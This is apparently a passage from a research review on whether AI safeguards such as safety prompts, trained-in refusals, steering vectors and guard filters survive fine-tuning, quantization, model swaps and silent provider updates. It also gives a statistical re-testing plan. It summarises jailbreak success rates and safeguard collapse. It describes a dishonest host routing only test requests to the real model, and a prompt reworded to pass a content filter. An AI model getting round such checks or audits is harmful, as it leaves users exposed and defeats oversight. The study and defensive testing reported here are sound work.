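Later training can also remove the rule. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), two models with extra safety training started with an attack success rate of 0%. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the rates rose to 59.6% and 85.7%. The models lost much less of the other knowledge they had recently learned.

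### When one protection undoes another

Even training for a different protection can do this. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, took six models and applied two defences to each, one after the other. They had two defences each for safety, privacy (making a model forget certain data) and fairness (reducing stereotypes), which gave 144 ordered combinations across the six models. They measured how much of the first defence's benefit the second one reversed:

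- regression = (risk after both − risk after the first) ÷ (starting risk − risk after the first)

On Llama 3.2 1B, for example, a standard form of safety training called DPO cut the attack success rate from about 65% to 46.7%. Privacy training then raised it to 51.0%, undoing about 23% of the reduction.

In 57 of the 144 combinations, the second defence achieved its own aim but weakened the first, though some of these losses were negligible. Safety training came first in 48 combinations. The second defence weakened it in 18 of these, and safety improved further in most of the others. The second defence reversed more than a fifth of the benefit in only nine.

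The outcome was hard to predict from the type of defence. The privacy training that weakened DPO on Llama 3.2 1B slightly strengthened a different kind of safety training on that model. When applied after DPO, it reversed 70% of the safety benefit on a small Gemma model but cut attack success on a larger one from 26.7% to 14.4%. One safety method, which trains a model against deliberately disturbed inputs, reversed between 19% and 72% of the fairness benefit in all 12 cases where it was applied after fairness training. Meng and colleagues ran each combination only once, so a second run might change which pairs conflict. Still, the results closely resemble the pairing view's account of prompts, with one training run in place of the prompt.

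They also looked for a cause in 11 selected cases. In all eight where the first defence weakened, the second had shifted the model's internal state in the opposite direction to the first. For six conflicts, they then added a penalty for such reversals to the second round of training. This removed the loss in every case and kept at least about 97% of the second defence's benefit. The penalty requires the model's internal states from before and after the first defence, so a customer who rents a model could not apply it.

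### Rehearsing safety during later training

Continual learning is the study of how to teach a model something new without erasing what it already knows. Alssum, Itani and colleagues applied its methods to safety in *Unforgotten Safety* (2025). They trained the Llama 2 7B base model on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmless requests that looked harmful, and then on 5,000 school mathematics problems.

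The most reliable method, Dark Experience Replay, stores some of the safety requests together with the raw scores that the safe model gave to each possible next token. During the mathematics training, it mixes those requests back in and penalises any drift from the stored scores:

- loss = error on the new task + λ × (current scores − stored scores)²

Here λ sets how much the old behaviour counts. The table compares it with ordinary fine-tuning and two methods that store no safety examples.

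| Training method | Attack success | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% |
| Penalise changes to weights that mattered for safety | 44.8% | 23.8% |
| Keep internal states close to the safe model's | 2.7% | 20.4% |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5% | 22.0% |

Replay needed only 250 stored examples and lowered accuracy by less than three points. But in a harder test, where a tenth of the new training data was harmful, the replay model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. In the same test, attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time with replay and 5.8% of the time with a simpler method that just mixes safety examples into the new training data. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on safety examples at all, which a deployer can do without special software.

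*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that trained-in safety held up better when the later training data were unlike the safety training data.

### Repairing a quantized model

Quantization calls for a different repair, because the developer usually still has the original model to copy from. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the original and quantized models the same requests, then train the quantized model to prefer the original's answers over its own. This resembles context distillation, with the original model taking the place of the prompted one.

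To protect the model's other abilities, Q-resafe updates only the weights that matter most for safety. It scores each weight by multiplying its value by the gradient, which measures how quickly the model's error on the safety examples changes with that weight. Updating the top 60% of weights cut the attack success rate on a 4-bit Llama 2 chat model from 42.2% to 1.8% in 1.2 hours on one graphics processor. Updating the top 20% cut it to 13.9%.

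Rounding may not have caused all of that damage, because the 42.2% matches the study's figure for QLoRA, which fine-tunes the model as well as quantizing it. A separate test used AWQ, which involves no fine-tuning, and let an attacker vary the settings that control how the model picks each word. Under one setting, attack success rose from 25.1% at 16 bits to 42.4% at 4 bits. These tests kept "the standard system prompts". If that means Meta's safety prompt, the figures measure attack success with a safety prompt in place, which studies of quantization rarely report. Without a matching run that omits the prompt, they still do not measure how much the prompt helps.

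For AWQ, Chen, Zhang and colleagues skipped the training and simply left the safety-critical weights at 16 bits, which brought attack success back to 25.0%. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* develops this idea with a score that favours weights that matter more for safety than for general ability:

- safety score = sensitivity on safety data − β × sensitivity on general data

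Sensitivity is the average squared gradient, and β sets how heavily general ability counts. The method adds a similar score for fairness and keeps the top 60% of weights at 16 bits. With the rest at four bits, the average is 11.2 bits per weight, which is more than an 8-bit build needs. Kaya found no significant change in refusals at eight bits, so a deployer with that much memory may not need the method. Protecting only 20% of the weights lowers the average to 6.4 bits, and on Llama 3.1 8B this still gave fewer harmful answers than the original on two English tests.

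Some results go beyond preserving the original model's safety. The original Llama 3.1 8B responded safely to 31.9% of harmful requests in Arabic, the ordinary AWQ build to 24.7% and the protected build to 89.1%. Keeping original weights cannot alone make a model much safer than the original, so the rounding of the remaining weights must have pushed it towards refusal. Kaya's experiments suggest that a different pattern of rounding errors could push it away from refusal. The study checked general usefulness but did not report how often the protected build refused harmless requests that sound dangerous.

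### Why a steering vector belongs to one model

Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, v, multiplied by a strength, α, to a model's internal state, h, at a chosen layer:

- h′ = h + αv

To make a model refuse more, a developer can use the refusal direction as v. Steering does not change the weights or add anything to the prompt. But it requires access to the model's internal state, which providers of rented models generally do not give.

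Training determines which numbers in a model's state carry which meaning. Suppose a tiny model has states of just two numbers and refuses more as the first one rises, so v is (1, 0). Another model could give identical answers with the two numbers swapped, and adding (1, 0) to its state would do nothing for refusal. If the angle between the old vector and the new model's refusal direction is φ, the share of the push in the right direction is cos φ, the cosine similarity of the two. At 60 degrees, that share is half. States can also differ in length. Llama 3.1 8B uses 4,096 numbers and Qwen2.5-7B uses 3,584, so a vector from one can't be added to the other's state. But a fine-tuned or quantized copy starts from the original's weights and usually keeps nearly the same coordinates.

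The right steering strength also varies between models. *Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) steered models to write longer or shorter answers. Qwen2.5-7B worked normally at strengths from −40 to 40, but Llama 3.1 8B only from −6 to 8. Beyond those limits, the models either wrote until they hit the length cap or stopped without writing anything.

Steering vectors can be unreliable even on the model they came from. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering worked on average, but its effect varied widely between inputs and was often the opposite of the one intended.

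### Reusing a vector after fine-tuning

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, tested whether a chat model's refusal direction still works after fine-tuning. On a medical version of Llama 2, they tried both the original model's direction and a new one extracted from the medical model. They wrote each direction into the weights of one layer, so the steering applies whenever the model runs.

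| Direction added | Success of optimised jailbreak strings | Success when the attacker varies the sampling settings and omits the chat template |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 18.4% |
| From the medical model | 25% | 16.4% |
| From the original model | 4% | 10.8% |

The old direction worked much better than the new one, although on two easier tests attack success stayed below 3% with either. The old direction worked best when applied at the layer where the medical model's own refusal direction was strongest. When it was applied at the layer it originally came from, the jailbreak strings still succeeded 20% of the time. Someone therefore still had to analyse the fine-tuned model to reuse the old direction.

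The full method, called SPECTRA, limits the push to requests that resemble harmful ones. It first finds the part of a layer's output that is most active on harmful requests, written Π, and scales the push by how strongly the output h points along the refusal direction r within that part:

- h′ = h + α(rᵀΠh)r

On a finance version of Gemma 2, this method cut attack success on harmful finance requests from 71.8% to 7.0%, and false refusals of ordinary requests rose by only 1.3 points. A plain steering vector in the same comparison raised false refusals by 91 points. The method had much less effect on a finance version of Llama 2, where attack success on finance requests fell only from 8.5% to 7.1%. The direction carried over, but Chhabra and colleagues still had to tune the settings for each model.

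Steering helps less after harsher fine-tuning. *COSMIC* (2025) extracted refusal directions from two models that their makers had fine-tuned to comply with everything. Steering with these directions lowered attack success by only 10–20%, and stronger steering gave inconsistent results.

In a test of mathematical reasoning, steering vectors lost some of their effect when moved between ordinary versions of a model. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), base models using vectors from an instruction-tuned or mathematics version improved 28% to 74% as much as they did with their own vectors. A safety vector that lost that much of its effect could leave a large gap in protection.

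### Reusing a vector after quantization

Quantization changes steering vectors very little. Bhandari and Wade extracted the same vector separately from each build, and its cosine similarity to the 16-bit version was at least 0.989 at eight bits and 0.945 at four. By the rule above, the 16-bit vector would deliver at least 94% of its push in the quantized build's direction. However, they steered each build only with its own vector and never tried the 16-bit one on a quantized build. They also tested only sentiment and answer length, after dropping a planned test of refusal.

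*One Vector or Many?* (2026) tested whether steering meant to make Gemma and Granite models less toxic could be reused after quantization. Four-bit quantization shifted the models' average internal states by 7–11%, and eight-bit quantization by 2–3%. The paper's steering method, which is more elaborate than a single vector, reduced toxicity more than a plain vector did, both at full precision and in every quantized condition. This is the steering evidence that comes closest to supporting the view that steering carries over, though toxic wording is a different problem from compliance with harmful requests.

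### Borrowing a direction from another family

A developer who wants to steer one family of models with another's vector needs a way to map between their internal representations. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) learned such a map from a small model to a larger one in the same family. Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, extended the idea across families, using Llama 3.1 8B to guide a Qwen model specialised for code, a Mistral model for mathematics and a Gemma model for medicine.

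The method starts by running 100 prompts through both models and fitting a matrix that converts the guide's internal states into the specialised model's. When a user's request arrives, the specialised model writes a few words without help. If its internal state then looks unsafe, the software computes a safety direction from the guide, converts it with the matrix and adds it to the specialised model's internal state for the next 50 tokens. After that, the specialised model continues alone.

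The gains were modest. Insecure code fell from 18% to 14% of answers to 351 requests, a difference of about 14 answers that could be due to chance. The mathematics model responded suitably to 96% of safety-sensitive test requests, up from 92%. The medical model already refused 99% of unsafe requests, and that rate did not change. The method caused almost no loss of ability, but Gan and colleagues did not test it against jailbreaks.

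For the Qwen model, the matrix has nearly 15 million entries, and many different matrices would fit 100 pairs of states equally well. A deployer who changed the main model would need to fit a new matrix, recalibrate the test for unsafe states and probably retune the strength, which differed sixtyfold between the code and medical models.

Steering can also end up in a model's weights. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), student models trained on number sequences from a steered teacher learned an internal direction that matched the teacher's steering vector. A developer could use this to make steering permanent, but a steered model's outputs may also pass the effect to a student by accident.

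### Separate filters

An input filter checks the user's request before it reaches the main model, and an output filter checks the answer before it reaches the user. Either can be a guard model, a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe.

Changing the main model does not alter a separate filter, but the level of harm can still rise. If an output filter catches a share c of the model's harmful answers, then:

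- harm reaching users = H(M) × (1 − c)

Suppose the filter catches 90% of harmful answers. If a new model gives harmful answers 10% of the time instead of 2%, the rate of harmful answers reaching users rises from 0.2% to 1%. If the new model also phrases its answers in ways the filter handles badly, so that the filter catches only 70% of the harmful ones, the rate rises to 3%.

Direct tests of guard models on a new model's outputs seem scarce. But the judges that researchers use to score attacks are similar software, and changes in style have caused them to make errors. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' judge, for example, marked many single-letter answers as unsafe. An output filter with the same fault would block harmless answers. An input filter avoids this problem because a new main model does not change what users type, at least until they adapt to it.

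An outside filter can also weaken if it is a prompt on a rented model. A provider's update weakened one of Ma and colleagues' toxicity prompts, and a move to a cheaper model weakened the *AEGIS* detection prompt. A deployer can avoid surprise updates by running a guard model on their own hardware and keeping its build fixed.

Fine-tuning a guard model, perhaps to teach it a company's own rules, can seriously damage it. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on harmless data, and all three got worse. The worst affected, IBM's Granite Guardian, went from refusing 85% of harmful prompts to refusing none, and its internal boundary between harmful and harmless requests disappeared. The proposed explanation is that a guard model stores its safety knowledge in a few highly specialised directions, leaving less to compensate if those are damaged. The behavioural test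 is only a rough guide to how many harmful requests the filter would have missed, because it used just 20 prompts, scored them by keywords, and counted refusals, whereas a guard model's job is to return a verdict.

There is little evidence on quantized guard models. Kaya's 8-bit chat models changed their behaviour on some requests while their overall rates held steady. A guard model's verdicts on borderline requests could presumably change in the same way.

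### What each safeguard depends on

The table assumes that the deployer changes the main model and leaves any filter unchanged. If the deployer changes the filter, the filter itself needs to be tested again.

| Safeguard | Depends on | New main model or distilled student | Quantized weights or compressed cache | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt | The model following it | Copy and re-test | Re-test, with long inputs if the cache evicts entries | Leave it out of the training data, add it afterwards, re-test |
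| Trained-in rule | One set of weights | Train again | Re-test, and repair if needed | Mix in safety examples during training, re-test |
| Steering vector | The model's coordinates and a suitable strength | Extract a new vector or fit a map, retune | Probably keep the vector, check the strength | Try the old vector, find the best layer, retune |
| Outside filter | Its own build and the text it reads | Test on the new model's outputs | Test on the new outputs | Test on the new outputs |

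The patch view is best supported for filters, the only alternative that needs no rebuilding when the main model changes. It is poorly supported for trained-in rules and steering, which are harder to move to a new model than a prompt is. A deployer also gains something by keeping more than one safeguard, because they fail under different changes. For example, fine-tuning can remove a trained-in rule without affecting a filter, and an update to a rented filter doesn't change the prompt.

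Controls that don't use a language model, such as OWASP's transaction limit, avoid all of these problems, but they work only for rules that software can check exactly, which excludes a ban on dangerous medical advice.

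## Why a lost fix can go unnoticed

When a safety prompt stops working, the model usually still answers quickly and fluently, so the product appears to work normally. OpenAI's *API Overview* lists what a developer can read alongside each response, including the processing time, a request ID and the remaining rate limit. A failed request returns an error code, but a harmful answer counts as a successful request, so the deployer sees the same signals as for a good one.

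The answers that a safety prompt prevents are also rare. Suppose a product handles 100,000 conversations a month, and one in a thousand contains a request that the prompt should stop. If the share of these requests that get a harmful answer rises from 2% to 40%, harmful answers rise from 2 to 40 a month, which is still only 0.04% of conversations. Even if every conversation were rated out of five and each of the 38 extra harmful answers lowered its rating by four points, the average rating would fall by less than 0.002 points.

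Users who ask for a dangerous answer and get it may not give low ratings, since they have little reason to complain. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o had done well in a trial with users. People do complain when a product refuses a reasonable request, so ordinary monitoring is better at catching a model that has become too strict than one that has become too lax.

### Quality can hold while refusals fall

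Deployers who compress a model often check that its answers are still good. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether that check can replace a safety test. The audit covers six open models from four families, in 51 combinations of model and format. Six are baselines, and the other 45 are either GGUF builds at various levels of rounding or 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ builds.

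Kadadekar measured quality using shared wording, coherence and BERTScore, which compares an answer's meaning with that of a reference answer. The safety tests covered refusals, jailbreaks, truthfulness and social bias. These tests measured the models' own behaviour, not the effect of a safety prompt.

Kadadekar calls a build a "hidden danger" if its quality is no more than two points below the baseline but its refusals have fallen by at least ten points. Nine builds met this definition.

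| Build | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B, AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

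A tenth build, Mistral-7B in Q2_K, narrowly missed the quality threshold and lost 11 points of refusals.

The AWQ build of Llama-3.2-1B lost most of its refusals, but its quality score rose. Quantization rarely makes a model better, so the score probably rose because the style or length of the answers changed. Someone who read the answers might have noticed that change, but someone who watched only the score would have seen an improvement and approved the build.

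No quality measure was a reliable guide to safety across the six models. Kadadekar compared 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure. In every pairing, the two measures moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others. Perplexity was also an unreliable guide to safety when Xu and colleagues compressed the KV cache.

The formats differed sharply. In the table below, "rejected" means that a build failed Kadadekar's full check, which includes the safety tests.

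| Format | Builds | Hidden dangers | Rejected | Largest change in refusals, by the judge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, about 5 to 8 bits | 16 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8.2 |
| GGUF, Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 3 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 4 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 5 | 51.4 |

Q4_K_M, AWQ and GPTQ all store weights in about four bits, so the number of bits is again a poor guide to safety, as the pairing view predicts. But AWQ looks much worse here than in some other studies, including Agnihotri and colleagues'. Kadadekar also added the AWQ and GPTQ results to earlier GGUF ones. If the two sets came from different serving software, a change of prompt template could explain part of the difference between them.

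The measured size of the losses also depends on the scoring method. The largest fall in the first table is 68 points, but no change exceeds 57 points when scored by the language-model judge. By that scoring, no Q3_K_S build changes by more than 8.2 points, so the one hidden danger in that format would not qualify as one. The refusal figures in the first table presumably come from another method, such as matching phrases.

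Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 items to check the first judge's labels. The two judges agreed on 89.9% of them, and none of the ten dangerous builds changed category. Still, no human labelled the answers. The largest models tested have about seven billion parameters, and the tests used single messages in English, so the results may not hold for larger models or longer conversations.

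### A screening index for compressed models

Kadadekar noticed that the dangerous builds had lost their stock refusals. Their refusals opened in more varied ways and ran longer. The proposed Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI) combines four features of a build's replies: how often the most common opening appears, how many different openings there are, how evenly the replies spread across them, and how long the refusals are. For each build:

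- RTSI = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

Here φ is how far a feature has moved from the baseline, scaled from 0 to 1 across all the builds, and w is larger for features that tracked the loss of refusals more closely. A build that scores below 0.10 counts as low risk. Of the 45 builds, 23 fell below that cutoff, and the other 22, including all ten dangerous ones, went to safety testing.

However, Kadadekar chose the index's features and cutoffs using the same 45 builds it was tested on, and recommends recalibrating it before using it elsewhere. Counting different openings alone caught nine of the ten. Calculating the index also requires the model's replies to harmful requests, and a deployer who has those replies could have a judge score them instead.

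Measuring the refusal direction inside the model did not reveal that refusals had collapsed in some builds. In every AWQ and GPTQ build that Kadadekar examined, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 to the original model's.

A provider's published scores can also mislead a deployer if they were measured without a system prompt. Anthropic measured how often two versions of Claude Sonnet acknowledged other points of view. Without a system prompt, the rate fell from 45.7% for Sonnet 5 to 41.4% for Sonnet 5.5. On claude.ai, where the system prompt asks for even-handedness, the rate rose from 52.9% to 60.2%. Anthropic may have changed the prompt between versions, and the test did not measure harmful answers. But safety scores could also move in opposite directions with and without a prompt, and a deployer who saw only the scores without one would then expect the wrong change in the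 product.

### What providers promise about fixed versions

A deployer who compresses a model knows that it has changed, but one who rents a model may not know if they chose an alias, a name that the provider can point at a new version. OpenAI's *Changelog* records four updates to the model behind the name chat-latest between June and November 2026, and each time recommends other models for production use. Google gives two weeks' notice by email before it points one of its "latest" names at a new version.

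An undated model name is no longer a reliable sign of an alias, which can move to a newer version. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the newest dated version of that model, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed version, because Anthropic stopped putting dates in names starting with the 4.6 generation. Google Cloud's *model versions* lists gemini-2.0-flash as an alias for gemini-2.0-flash-001, while gemini-2.5-flash appears as both an alias and the stable version it points to.

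The three companies promise different things about a fixed version:

- **Anthropic** says that it does not update the weights or configuration behind a fixed name. The request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, and occasionally this causes "minor differences" in behaviour.
- **OpenAI** warns that the way a model responds to prompts can change between versions. It advises developers to use fixed versions and to run their own evaluations.
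- **Google** says that stable models "usually don't change".

Anthropic's promise is the most precise, but it covers only the weights, not the rest of the build. When a deployer tests a safety prompt, a safety classifier may be blocking some requests before they reach the model, whether or not the deployer knows it. If the provider later relaxes the classifier, some of those requests will reach the model, and the safety prompt will not have been tested on them.

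Providers sometimes announce changes to a model that keeps its name. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images, and recommended that affected developers rerun their evaluations. The fix improved both models, but a deployer whose safety prompt covers images would still have had reason to retest that prompt.

Staying on a fixed model version also only postpones a change, because providers retire old models. Google Cloud released gemini-2.0-flash-001 in February 2025 and set its retirement for June 2026. OpenAI gives notice of retirements so that customers can test a replacement. A retirement is hard to miss, since requests to a retired model typically return an error, but a deployer who rushes to clear that error may not notice that a safety fix has stopped working. For those short of time, Google Cloud suggests switching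 to the recommended model and testing "all mission critical features". A team that doesn't think of its safety prompt as a feature could easily leave it out of those tests.

The software interface can change as well. OpenAI shut down its Assistants API in August 2026, so developers who used it had to move to the Responses API. The forum post *OpenAI Responses API changes models' behavior* reports that some fine-tuned models act differently through that interface, and asks what this means for a model already evaluated as safe. GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, also changed how the Responses API handles the top-level instructions field, where a developer might well put a safety prompt.

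### How outsiders detect undisclosed changes

Anyone may host an open model, and hosts don't always run the same build. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared commercially hosted Llama models with the weights Meta released. They collected many answers from each and tested statistically whether both sets could have come from the same model. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 hosted versions differed from Meta's. Some differed more from the original than an entirely different model would have.

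That test compares hosts at one moment. To catch changes over time, an outsider has to keep checking, which can be expensive with long answers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a way to do it for about 14 cents a year per model. Some providers report the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely next tokens. The researchers sent the single letter "x" every hour and recorded these numbers for one token of output. The numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so they compared averages from before and after each point in time:

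- S = average over tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

The method flagged a change when S was above 1 and far above its usual level for that model. In tests on open models, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

Over more than four months, they tracked 189 hosted models from ten providers and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. That is a little under one change per hosted model per year. They found none in the 19 models they tracked at OpenAI. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

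Because many providers don't report log probabilities, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that needs only the model's answers. It looks for inputs where the two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied, so that the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, even at temperature zero. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

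Suppose two tokens are tied and the tester sends the same input three times. An unchanged model would give the same token all three times in a quarter of cases, so that result is only weak evidence of a change. With five such inputs, it would do so on every input only about once in a thousand tests, which makes the evidence strong. The researchers used five inputs and three daily samples to monitor 53 hosted models for 23 days, and eight of them changed. A public notice confirmed one case, in which the host Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion parameters.

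Both methods have gaps that matter for safety prompts:

- They show that something changed, not what. In one case in the 2025 study, the change was probably a superficial one in how the host turned tokens into text.
- A provider could tighten or loosen a safety classifier without affecting the reply to the letter "x", so neither method would be likely to notice.
- GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does not report log probabilities or let developers set the temperature. That rules out the first method and makes the second much harder to use.
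- A dishonest host could recognise test requests and send only those to the original model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes this problem and proposes a test meant to be harder to evade, including when a host serves a 4-bit version for only part of its traffic.

A deployer can still use these methods as a cheap alarm that tells them when to rerun their safety tests.

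### Changes under a fixed name

There is weaker evidence that a major provider's model has changed its behaviour under a fixed name. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared answers from a fixed Claude version in June and August and found that the model had begun to refuse two veterinary questions. A change in Anthropic's safety classifiers would explain this without any change to the weights. In a small manual test, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed a check for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced infrastructure change was responsible, but a single answer can also vary by chance.

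*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a silent update to gpt-4o-2024-08-06 is the only plausible explanation for a change in its results. In May 2026, eight runs of an experiment with AI agents showed a clear effect when this model was the evaluator. In June, all eight runs of the same experiment showed exactly zero effect. However, a fault in the experiment or a change in the interface could also have produced eight exact zeros, and OpenAI has not confirmed an update.

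Some changes are accidents that the provider misses too. According to Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected them, even though they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. If the company that runs the model can miss a fault that large, a customer with a few thousand conversations a day has little chance of noticing a subtler one through ordinary use.

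The problem is worse with unofficial resellers, which offer well-known models at a discount or in countries where the provider does not sell. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these services. Of the 24 models on offer, 11 failed a test of whether they were the model named. Harmfulness scores ranged from slightly below those of the official model to nearly twice as high. Accuracy sometimes fell too. On a set of medical questions, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% and the resold versions about 37%, a drop that a deployer who measured accuracy would have noticed. A deployer who buys from a reseller therefore cannot assume that a safety prompt is running on the model it was written for, although these tests do not prove that a reseller deliberately swapped the model.

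### Failures that announce themselves

Some updates break a prompt in an obvious way. *Azure OpenAI Model Upgrades* (ShwetaI, 2025) describes moving a Microsoft project from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o mini on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The system prompt, written for an ordinary task rather than for safety, told the model in capital letters to turn survey answers into a document. It had worked for months, but after the move every affected request returned an error. Azure's content filter was blocking the prompt before the model read it. ShwetaI fixed the problem by softening the wording and removing unusual symbols.

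An Apple developer had a similar experience without changing anything. In *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, the developer writes that requests to Apple's built-in model began to fail with guardrail errors around the release of iOS 26.5, though the same requests had worked a couple of weeks earlier. The developer found out because users complained that part of the app had stopped working. This is one person's report, and the cause is unconfirmed.

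In both cases a safeguard became stricter. If Apple's guardrails had become looser, the app would have kept working and its users would probably have had nothing to report.

A safety prompt could also trigger a content filter, particularly if it lists the kinds of harm to avoid. The product would then fail safely, because no request would reach the model. But if a developer softened the wording until the error disappeared, passing the filter would not show that the new prompt still makes the model refuse harmful requests.

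## What re-testing requires of a deployer

Ordinary monitoring seldom shows that a safety prompt has stopped working, so a deployer has to test for it. On the pairing view, they have to do this every time the build changes. Rerunning the old test on the new build would show whether the level has risen, but not whether the prompt or the model caused the rise, and the two faults need different repairs.

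### The four-cell test

The deployer sends the same harmful requests to the old build, M, and the new build, N, each with and without the safety prompt. The four harmful-answer rates split the change in level into two parts:

- change in level = [H(N) − H(M)] − [gain on N − gain on M]

The first bracket is the change in the model's own behaviour, and the second is the change in the prompt's effect. In the invented cases below, the old build gave harmful answers to 20% of requests without the prompt and 2% with it.

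| New build, without → with the prompt | Diagnosis | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 20% → 2% | No change | Keep the prompt |
| 40% → 10% | Weaker model | Add a filter or choose another build |
| 20% → 12% | Weaker prompt | Check that the model receives the whole prompt, then rewrite it |
| 7% → 18% | The prompt does harm | Remove it, and retrain without it if fine-tuning was the cause |
| 1% → 1% | The model no longer needs the prompt | Consider deleting it |

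The fourth case resembles Llama 2 after Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned it with Meta's prompt in every example. Removing the prompt would still leave a level of 7%, so the product would need another safeguard in the meantime.

Each cell also needs harmless requests that sound dangerous, to catch over-refusal. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in ordinary question answering, after a customer-service system at the software company Verint was moved off Claude 3 Haiku. An automatic tool rewrote the prompt for one of the replacements, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. On the company's own test set, estimated correctness rose by about 7 or 8 points, depending on the version, but the share of questions the model answered with "I don't know" also rose, from 2.1% to 6.4% or 7.5%. The improvement in correctness disappeared on a public test set.

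Deleting a prompt takes more evidence than keeping it, because a small test that finds no difference may have missed one. If the true rate of harmful responses is 1% with or without the prompt, showing that deletion raises it by less than one percentage point takes about 1,220 requests per cell (for 80% power and a one-sided 5% error rate). The best reason to run a test this large is that the prompt may be making the model refuse harmless requests.

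A deployer who deletes an instruction should keep its text and the requests used to test it, since a later model may need it again. Recording which model each instruction was written for also helps. For instance, Google Cloud's migration guide suggests adding lines against flattery and overclaiming if Gemini 3.5 Flash becomes sycophantic. A deployer who adds those lines should test them again when replacing that model.

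### How many requests it takes

If a build gives no harmful answers to n requests, the highest true rate of harmful answers that is still plausible at 95% confidence is about 3/n. A build with no failures in 300 requests could therefore still fail about 1% of the time. Twenty requests are too few to show much, because a build that fails 3% of the time would pass all 20 more than half the time.

Comparing two builds takes more. For an unpaired test, with different requests for each build, the number per build is:

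- n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates, 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a rise from 1% to 3% takes about 765 requests per build. These requests need to be distinct, because sending 77 requests ten times each gives much less information about requests outside the test set.

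Finding the cause of a rise takes more requests than detecting it. Suppose the rate with the prompt goes from 2% to 7% while the rate without it stays at 20%. About 270 requests per build would detect the rise, but showing that the prompt's effect had shrunk takes about 1,270 requests for each build with the prompt and the same number without it. It makes sense to test both builds with the prompt first and look for the cause only if the rate has changed, provided the old build will still be available.

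Testing one prompt in one language takes four cells of 765 harmful requests, or 3,060, plus the same number of harmless ones, for a total of 6,120. A deployer with two safety prompts for different harms, three languages, and three candidates to replace the old build would need 73,440 requests. Casey and colleagues chose two replacement models because neither alone covered every region and could also process files.

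That larger plan also compares the level 18 times. If each independent comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 60%. Dividing the 5% across the 18 comparisons lowers that chance to about 5% but raises the requirement from 765 requests to about 1,430. A deployer can instead choose in advance the few comparisons that would block a release. The slice tests that Ma and colleagues recommend are similar, since each fails only when its score moves past a set threshold.

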